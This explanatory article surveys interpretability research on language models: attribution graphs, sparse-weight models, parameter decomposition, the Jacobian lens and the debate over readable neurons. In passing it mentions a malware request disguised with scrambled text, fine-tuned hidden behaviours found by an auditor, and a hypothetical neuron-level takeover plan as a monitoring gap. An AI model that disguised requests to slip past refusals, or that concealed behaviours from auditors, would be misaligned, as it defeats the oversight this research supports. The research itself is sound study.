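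The features for combinations, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", work like entries in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs them. Before the nonlinear function, a feature's total input is a contribution from the first number plus one from the second. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same amount as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so a feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, so other features have to recognise particular combinations first.

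The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the last-digit features disrupted the last-digit route and left the estimate of size mostly intact, which supported the graph's separation of the two routes. But the graph did not always predict the exact wrong answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. When they suppressed the feature for a final 9, it answered 91, not the 92 that 6 plus 6 would suggest.

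A model's description of its own method can be plausible but wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, its reply described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They traced the answer within that same conversation and found the parallel routes again, with no sign of a carried 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately.

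This method resembles the Clock algorithm of the small addition networks. Kantamneni and Tegmark, working at the same time as the Anthropic team, found directions in language models that track a number's size and its remainders modulo 2, 5, 10 and 100, and concluded that the models use a version of the Clock. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two accounts largely compatible, but some important features in their graphs, such as those for numbers beginning with 95, do not fit a description in sines and cosines.

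Addition is also an unusually favourable case, because researchers can plot a feature's activation for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Before making these plots, the team labelled the features from ordinary text and made numerous mistakes, such as taking the feature for "6 plus 9" to be a feature for sums ending in 5. Researchers have no complete table for checking other kinds of features, such as those related to refusing a request.

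### How often it works, and what is missing

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own judgement of how often the method succeeded and does not measure how much of the model's computation they traced. They chose their published examples from the successes, and say that even in these examples they describe only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

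Error terms are one reason tracing fails. They feed into later features but cannot themselves be traced back to anything. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malicious software that the researchers had disguised with scrambled capital letters and extra characters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request.

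Freezing the attention patterns leaves a different gap. A graph can include the information that a head moves from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the source token. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A to C. The graph for the answer "B" contained little besides a feature for the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the answer, because that step depended on the attention patterns.

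*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover this step by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) instead uses a single forward pass, without a replacement model, to identify the signals that make a head attend to a token.

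Inactive features can matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain a confident wrong answer, a researcher would have to know why those features were off, but the graphs include only active features unless somebody adds others by hand.

Even the parts that a graph covers may be inaccurate. Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on one feature of ablating the other, which makes the graph useful for finding candidates to test. But when Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement model, the results were only reasonably similar one layer later, and the differences grew considerably over the following layers. Larger dictionaries worsened the errors in the size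 of the effects.

Each graph also explains only one prompt, whereas the formula for modular addition covers every input. The transcoder's weights are the same for all prompts, so in principle they could provide a general account. This worked fairly well for two-digit addition once Ameisen and colleagues restricted the analysis to features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems. Outside such narrow domains, the strongest weights often connect features that are never active together, so these connections don't affect what the model does. Features can also be too specific. The team found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them.

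Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) made the method available for open-weights models. Researchers from five organisations then replicated and extended the results in work published on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Other teams can therefore check the method, but most of the evidence on Claude models comes from Anthropic, which makes them. Transcoders were also developed from sparse autoencoders, which have done poorly in practical tasks such as classifying and steering outputs.

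### Training a model with few connections

These tools are all meant to make an existing model readable. OpenAI, the developer of GPT-4, has tried to train models that are easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), its researchers forced most weights to be exactly zero during training, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which should make it less likely to take part in several unrelated computations.

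To find the circuit for a simple behaviour, the researchers remove as many neurons and other nodes as they can while the model still performs the task. They fix each removed node at its average activation over the training text instead of setting it to zero. Circuits found this way were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a circuit for closing a string in Python code, where the closing quotation mark must match the opening one. In an early MLP layer, one neuron detects the opening mark and another detects whether it is single or double. A later attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit uses five entries of the running vector, the two neurons and two channels of the attention head, and it still works when the rest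 of the model is removed.

This comes closer to reconstruction than an attribution graph does, because the circuit is part of the original network, needs no error terms, and includes the attention step. In a summary of the work, Leo Gao (2025) stresses that the circuits hold across inputs, not just for a single prompt, and go down to individual neurons and attention channels. But each circuit covers one behaviour from a hand-picked set, and a neuron might do something else on other texts. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) takes up this problem, using an automated pipeline to test whether individual weights can be understood over all the training text.

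For a model of a given size, fewer nonzero weights make circuits easier to read but predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the paper's ICML 2026 version describes scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping circuits readable as an unsolved problem. A dense model with 32 billion weights has roughly a thousand times as many. The paper also reports preliminary attempts to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. Unless such attempts succeed, researchers can learn little from a readable sparse model about how the models in common use work.

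### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition starts from a trained model's weights instead of its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that the weights are a natural place to look for a model's mechanisms because training encodes them there. The method splits the weights into components that sum to the original weights, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input.

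For example, the first layer of the six-weight network for the distance between x and y can be split into two components that add up to it. One holds the first neuron's two input weights, the other holds the second neuron's, and both have zeros everywhere else. When x = 5 and y = 2, only the first component matters. The second neuron's sum is −3, which becomes an activation of zero, so removing or weakening its input weights leaves the output at 3. When y is larger than x, only the second component matters.

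In a large network, the components aren't known in advance, so an algorithm has to find them. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the first version of such an algorithm in early 2025. It trains a set of components to add up to the original weights, estimates how much each contributes to a given output, and keeps only the highest-ranked ones active. A successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, uses much simpler components, each of which responds to one direction in a layer's input and produces output along one direction. It also learns to predict which components matter for each input, so researchers no longer have to fix the number of active components.

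The latest version from the interpretability company Goodfire is adversarial parameter decomposition, which *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies to a language model. The decomposition has to preserve the model's outputs even when an adversary picks which supposedly unnecessary components to remove, aiming to do the most damage. Random removals would be a weaker test because many small effects mostly cancel out, like the small errors in the largest-of-four transformers. An adversary can remove only the components whose effects add up.

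Goodfire's researchers then trace how the components interact to produce an output, which gives a circuit made of weights. These components stay the same for every input, unlike the error terms and frozen attention patterns of an attribution graph. If an input needs only a few components, one could in principle skip the others, but only if finding out which ones to skip takes less computation than using them all. The method is still changing quickly. *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026) proposes a variant that ties the components to the activations they read and write, and is intended for larger models.

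### Words the model is ready to produce

Anthropic's newest tool gives up on decomposing everything and looks for one kind of information. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask which words an activation would tend to make the model produce, now or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, uses derivatives. A small change to the running vector at layer ℓ and token t changes the final vector at that token and the ones after it, and the derivative measures by how much. Averaging over token positions and a thousand prompts gives one matrix per layer:

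J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

To read a vector h, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale it, and apply the model's final weights to get a score for each token. The lens replaces the remaining layers with a single linear step. Averaging over many contexts is meant to pick out a general tendency to produce a word, rather than a connection found in only one text.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens gives "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 two-step questions and randomly chosen replacements. The swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of cases with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with each of Sonnet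 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Because the lens selects directions for their effect on outputs, swapping the direction for "spider" might change the answer only because it contains some of the direction for "8". Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers instead. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, as one would expect if the model first identified the animal and then determined how many legs it has.

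The J-space is the researchers' name for the set of vectors that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually at most 25. In the model's middle layers, about 25 directions were typically active at once. They accounted for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations, but their effect was disproportionately large. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers constructed a representation of the intermediate concept without using the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the outside part. When they prevented the outside part from influencing the J-space later in the computation, swapping it changed the answer as expected in only 6% of cases.

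But the J-space does not carry everything. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage while researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The model evidently had access to the same information by another route.

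Removing the ten strongest directions at each token also affected some tasks much more than others. When the researchers did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely fell. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less if the model wrote out its intermediate steps. Anthropic says in its summary that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts and using correct grammar.

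The lens also has only one direction per vocabulary token, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to write. In 192 tests that applied the same swap to different questions, such as those about a country's capital and its language, the model gave the expected answer 76 times, or 101 times when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps of countries worked best, and swaps of number words worked poorly. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a form that the lens does not match. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can at least try the method.

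For longer calculations, the lens can recover the order of the steps. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the value 21 reached the top of the ranking first, then 42 several layers later, and finally 49. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed by intervention that the model used these values at those depths. Explaining how the weights turn 21 into 42 would still require tracing the layers in between.

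## Can individual neurons be understood?

Most of the tools described so far look for units other than a model's own neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list three observations that led the field to stop focusing on neurons. First, many neurons fire on several unrelated inputs, and automatically written explanations often describe them poorly. Second, representations seem to change from layer to layer, so a finding about one layer might not apply to the next. Third, some computations, such as recalling a fact, seem to involve many neurons at once.

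In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* made the case for learned features, citing a neuron in a small language model that was active in many unrelated contexts. A possible explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the example of two neurons representing five concepts. The two activations are the coordinates of a point, and each concept is assigned one of five directions, spaced 72° apart. A later layer checks for a concept by measuring how far the point lies along that concept's direction. If only "dog" is active, with strength 1, then "dog" reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81, so a threshold of 0.5 correctly identifies "dog". But if "dog" and "heart" are both active at strength 1 and "apple" lies between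 them, "apple" reads 0.62 while "dog" and "heart" read only 0.19 each, so the same threshold detects "apple" and misses the two active concepts.

In this scheme, concepts can share a neuron whether or not they are related. If large networks work this way, researchers learn almost nothing from seeing which concepts share a neuron, and they have to separate the concepts, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, before studying the network.

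### Cats, cars and V shapes

Nick Cammarata helped establish this view. He co-authored *Zoom In* (2020), a study of InceptionV1 that contained the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons, and later started OpenAI's project for explaining neurons automatically. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, rejected the view on 15 October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early evidence. He attributes much of that evidence to flaws in the old architecture and weak tools, and thinks the rest is mostly neurons grouping related things.

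The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* says that, as far as anyone can tell, cats and cars share no underlying feature that the neuron responds to. Cammarata had seen the neuron's images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might show, and his answer was a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

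These further cases are the real evidence for the V shape, because one can find something in common between almost any two pictures. The explanation is convincing only if it also fits pictures of other things. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does still detect cats and cars. He uses the V shape only to explain why the same neuron detects both.

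*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread out into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah took this to mean that the network was storing information about the car in those neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons. He never saw another such circuit and knows of none in the literature.

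Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Design was already known to affect interpretability. In a 2022 experiment summarised in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, a different activation function increased the share of neurons that seemed to match human concepts.

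Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network over a 300-fold range of sizes. This is probably the best test in the essay, because the two hypotheses predict different results. Under superposition, a smaller network should pack more unrelated things into each neuron. He found that smaller networks' neurons covered broader categories instead. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific kinds. But this result is for an image classifier, and language models have to store far more varied material.

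Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion about neurons in language models to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Somebody who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. Another neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. The addresses were encoded in Base64, and when Cammarata decoded them, he found "pr" words there too.

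### What the percentages count

The essay's most widely repeated figures suggest that the share of neurons understood jumped from under 2% to about 90%. The lower figure is from 2023, when the OpenAI project found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons (roughly 5,200) interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata has since gone back to GPT-2 XL with newer AI tools, and Hindustan Times reports that he judged about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons to have one main meaning.

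A random sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference between 1.7% and 70%. Better tools explain some of the difference, but the standard also changed. The 2023 project tested how well automatically written explanations fitted the neurons. The new count is of neurons with one main meaning. That standard is easier to meet if the main meaning leaves out part of what the neuron does.

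The 90% figure is for Qwen3-32B, an open-weights model, and it counts "neuron poles" instead of neurons. Poles matter because many newer language models use a different kind of neuron, called a SwiGLU or gated neuron. The neurons in the six-weight network replace negative sums with zero, so their activations are never negative. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights and computes two sums, a gate g and a value u. Its activation is

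a = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

For a large positive g, SiLU(g) is close to g and the gate is open. For a large negative g, SiLU(g) is close to zero and the gate is nearly closed. With g = 4, the activation is 7.86 if u = 2 and −7.86 if u = −2. With g = −4 and u = 2, it is only −0.14. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector w by this activation and adds the result to the running vector, so a positive activation moves the running vector in the direction of w and a negative one moves it in the opposite direction. These two signs are the neuron's poles, and they can serve different functions.

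Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that another 7% or so have two related jobs, and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood. This estimate counts each pole separately, so a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two successes, although earlier researchers would have called it polysemantic. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of having one main job, both poles would have one main job in 81% of neurons, and some of those neurons would still have two unrelated jobs, one for each pole.

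*I Can See Everything*, a review of the essay and the reactions to it, also concludes that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models and different tests. The two GPT-2 XL figures are at least for the same network.

Cammarata acknowledges that the result depends heavily on thresholds. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the count depends on how weak an activation can be and still be included. The tool can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations occurred where the next word was "boat", and the tool missed the connection because it looked only at the preceding text. When he counted only strong activations in the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but he says these samples were relatively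 small. He calls the Qwen audits preliminary and the whole argument a working hypothesis.

A judge looking for one main job will sometimes find one where none exists. Interpreting the 90% requires knowing how often the same judge finds a main job in sets of texts unrelated to any single neuron.

### Goodfire's measurements

A technical paper co-written by Cammarata followed on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. The researchers asked how many neurons matter at a time, how many different functions a neuron has, and whether a short description can predict when it fires.

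For the first question, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts on every forward pass, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. This left 320 of 4,096 neurons active in each layer, plus a shared expert, which they left unchanged. Most of a neuron's influence on the rest of the model came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The result suggests that a researcher can ignore most weak activations when explaining how the model processes ordinary text, although an average can hide larger losses on particular tasks.

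To count a neuron's jobs, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then grouped the cases with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Connections define a job better than similarity between the activating texts does, because texts that look unrelated to a reader can lead to the same computation. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic even by this definition. For example, one neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

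For the third question, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A second model, the judge, received only the description and had to distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text. It was right 95% of the time. But random text is an easy comparison, so a description can pass even if it is too broad. If the *Titanic* neuron's description were "ships", the judge would still reject almost every random passage.

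When a neuron rarely fires, most of the passages the judge picks out can also be wrong. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. Among 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would pick out about 51, and at most one of them would be correct.

Tigges and colleagues therefore also ran a harder test. In passages where a neuron fires strongly, the judge used the neuron's description to guess its activation on each token. The researchers replaced the real activations with these guesses and measured how much this reduced the damage caused by ablating the neuron. The guesses recovered 73% of what could be restored. Using the descriptions, the system could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture what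 drives the neurons, at least when they fire strongly.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), working separately from Goodfire, had already reached a similar conclusion about sparsity. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* showed that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. If this holds generally, researchers can trace circuits without first training a transcoder and without the error terms from its imperfect reconstruction.

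On 28 November, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) reported a less favourable result in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The researcher noted that all of Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model and repeated the measurement on 23 open models, keeping the strongest neurons for each token and allowing the loss to rise by the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, and three other families of dense models showed the same trend. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so a person trying to explain one token would have many more neurons to follow.

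### What a neuron adds to the output

The other follow-up, which Anthropic published on 23 November, came partly out of its Fellows programme. Anthropic had done much to popularise learned features, so it had no obvious reason to favour neurons. Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron contributes to the output by using the J-lens to translate the neuron's vector w into words. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

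One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct contributes the name "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the model gets "John" from −w. The neuron's effect on the output is simple, even though its inputs mix hacking with the Bible.

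In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Each neuron has only one output vector, so it can't write one concept for hacking prompts and an independent one for Gospel prompts. It could still use its positive pole for one concept and its negative pole for another, but this figure would not count that as a mixture because it includes only concepts contributed at the same time. The J-lens might also miss a second concept that no single token expresses.

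The other two observations that had discouraged researchers also looked less serious. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when Shone and Dunlap moved it to most other layers, which suggests that an interpretation from one layer can be used in another. Facts were spread over many neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still interpret its parts.

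Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons with other tools on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had introduced. These results are useful because the method needs no training, but the comparison with trained classifiers shows that a readable neuron isn't always the best detector of what it represents.

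### Where superposition may still apply

The evidence against superposition concerns MLP neurons, but a language model can also store information elsewhere. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the running vector (the residual stream) but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that overlapping features everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worth it. The running vector also needs compression much more, because many neurons write to it. Linsefors adds that Goodfire's own parameter decomposition found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas superposition would suggest more.

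*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, an earlier study of over 100 features in seven language models, found that early layers represented many features by overlapping combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single higher-level feature. These results conflict with Linsefors's view of the early layers and fit Cammarata's account better in the middle ones.

Goodfire doesn't expect neurons to be enough either. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, but forecasts that researchers will need separate tools for attention and for the residual stream. So even if Cammarata is right about every neuron, autoencoders could still be useful for the residual stream, which the neurons read from and write to.

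### The critics

Early reactions varied widely. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought the essay's publication might be one of the most important days in the history of deep learning, though in *The Beauty of Something Grown* he grants that Cammarata may well be wrong. *I Can See Everything* quotes Evžen Wybitul, who saw excitement mostly among OpenAI staff outside interpretability, while researchers in the field, including Leo Gao, were calling the essay "fine". Gao has worked on both sparse autoencoders and weight-sparse models, two responses to the difficulty of reading ordinary neurons. The review accepts that many more neurons have a central concept than people had thought, but rejects the idea that this nearly solves interpretability.

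Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind and was the first author of the study of addition modulo 113, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

The history of the "iy" neuron connects "diy" with "do it yourself", but someone monitoring the model still has to know which of the two made the neuron fire. In his essay, Cammarata partly anticipates this problem. He thinks it matters little whether we count closely related meanings as one thing or several, and much more why they share a neuron. That is a fair answer for planning research, because a researcher who knows one meaning of a neuron can look for the others nearby, but it doesn't help much with monitoring.

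Researchers who accept widespread polysemanticity may disagree with Cammarata less than it seems, because he agrees that many neurons respond to several things but claims that those things are usually related. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), for example, starts from the premise that individual neurons respond to several distinct concepts, and uses a team of AI agents to find them because a single explanation misses some.

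Nanda also worries about completeness, Hindustan Times reports. Researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that nothing is missing. His example is a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. This is hard to rule out because there are so many combinations. In one layer of Goodfire's model, 320 active neurons form about 51,000 pairs, not counting larger groups or other layers. Cammarata replies in the essay that understanding accumulates. Each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword, so the last parts should be easier than the first. He also draws a stronger conclusion, that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls it highly speculative.

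Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome because its business is interpretability, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026. Independent work supports the general claim that neurons are more usable than the field had assumed, and Shone and Dunlap found few mixed outputs by a different method. The sparsity result is the one outsiders have checked most directly, and inneratom-ai found that it varies widely between models. The 90% estimate, the 70% estimate for GPT-2 XL and the results for the retrained InceptionV1 still rest on Cammarata's own judgements. Head Topics reports that the essay has not been peer reviewed.

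### Neurons under the four tests

Legible neurons would mainly help a model pass the description test. Goodfire's modes and Shone and Dunlap's readings of outputs are better descriptions than a list of activating texts because they include how the neuron affects the rest of the model. Both groups also intervened on neurons, which is a first step toward passing the intervention test. To pass it fully, they would have to predict the specific change in the model's answer when a particular neuron is altered.

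Goodfire's descriptions predict the firing of single neurons, whereas the prediction test requires predicting the model's outputs on new inputs. Even a correct description of every neuron would leave out attention, which determines what information reaches the neurons. In the modular-addition network, simple formulas fitted most of the neurons long before anyone could explain how the neurons worked together.

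None of this work attempts reconstruction, and predicting a neuron's activation from its description currently takes more computation than running the neuron. With a running vector of 5,000 entries, a gated neuron has about 15,000 weights and uses roughly 30,000 FLOPs per token. A dense model with 32 billion weights that predicts the activation from a description uses 64 billion FLOPs for every token it processes, about two million times as many, and its predictions for that one neuron are imperfect.

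## Why do readable parts not yet explain a model's behaviour?

In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Paul Christiano contrasts GPT-5.6 with computations that people understand. Nobody can derive the model's success rate on random mathematics problems from its weights. One of his comparisons is counting how often random numbers are prime. People can estimate this share without testing any numbers. Half of all whole numbers are not divisible by 2, two thirds are not divisible by 3, four fifths are not divisible by 5, and so on. For numbers near a billion, multiplying these fractions for every prime up to the square root gives 5.4%. The true share is about 4.8%, and mathematicians can explain the difference too.

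Nobody has a comparable calculation for GPT-5.6. Christiano worries that if we don't know why a model succeeds, we also don't know which change in the problems would make it fail. Readable neurons and features have not solved this. To derive the success rate, a researcher would need to know which parts of the model a typical problem uses, how often each part goes wrong, and how the errors interact.

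### From single steps to the whole answer

A researcher can know exactly how reliable each step of a model's solution is and still not know how many problems the model solves, because that also depends on whether the steps fail on the same problems. As an illustration, suppose a solution takes 100 steps, all of which must be right, and each step is right on 99% of problems. The model solves 99% of the problems if all the steps fail on the same ones, 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) if the steps fail independently, and none if each step fails on a different 1%.

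Experiments on factual questions show a similar gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied questions that require two lookups, such as finding a novel's author and then the author's birthplace. They found that language models often answer both parts correctly when asked separately, but fail on the combined question. They also found that models get combined questions right in two ways, one where the intermediate answer appears in the model's activations and one where it leaves no detectable trace. A complete account of both lookups would therefore not predict the answer without also explaining which route the model takes for a given question.

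An explanation's own small errors can also grow from one layer to the next, as they did in Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model. Small errors may instead cancel out, but Gross and colleagues suspected that there is often no short explanation for why.

### Several explanations for one network

Even if an explanation passes every test, a different one may pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks for which they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, including these two:

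(x or y) and not (x and y)

(x and not y) or (y and not x)

Both formulas give the right output for every input, but their intermediate steps differ. If x and y are both 1, the two steps of the first formula ("x or y" and "x and y") are true, while the two steps of the second are false.

The researchers tried every possible selection of neurons and connections in a network with six hidden neurons, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then interpreted each neuron as a logical operation and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

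They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied activations from one run into another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to neurons. Even a perfect score didn't identify the algorithm in this case, which is a serious problem for the intervention test.

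When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, at least up to four operations. This gives some hope for language models, which must do many things with the same weights. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks differ drastically from language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

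Whether having 45,500 explanations is a problem depends on what they are for. They all predict the same outputs on the tested inputs, so any one is adequate there. They may disagree on other inputs or after damage to the network, and a researcher would then need to know which one is right. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation will solve this. They suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. The proofs for group-operation networks met a similar requirement, and they distinguished two rival accounts that ablation could not.

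### Arithmetic with many narrow rules

An explanation can also be correct but too long to reason with. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that the four language models they studied do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules, rather than with a general method or memorised examples.

Researchers gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activations of single components with those from another problem. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce it. Each of these neurons responds to a pattern in the numbers. For example, one neuron raises the scores of all answers between 150 and 180 when the result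 of a subtraction falls in that range.

In a simplified example, three such rules together produce the exact answer to 226 − 68. One favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers from 140 to 160, and a third favours numbers ending in 8. Only 158 gets support from all three, though no single rule contains that answer or is a method of subtraction.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. They counted a match if the problems that activated a neuron overlapped enough with those the rule predicted. The circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer. But they calculated this figure only on problems the model solves, so it doesn't measure how often the model fails. To derive the failure rate from the rules, someone would have to check whether the right answer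 scores highest for each of the roughly 500,000 additions with a sum of up to 1,000, and the rules would then offer little advantage over running the model.

Later work has found more order in these rules. Arora and colleagues found single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that track the last digit or the tens digit of a sum, like the features Anthropic had traced in Claude for 36 + 59. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tested three Llama models on sums written in digits, in words and as code. The neurons mostly followed the same broad rules in all three forms, but the exact type of rule matched less often.

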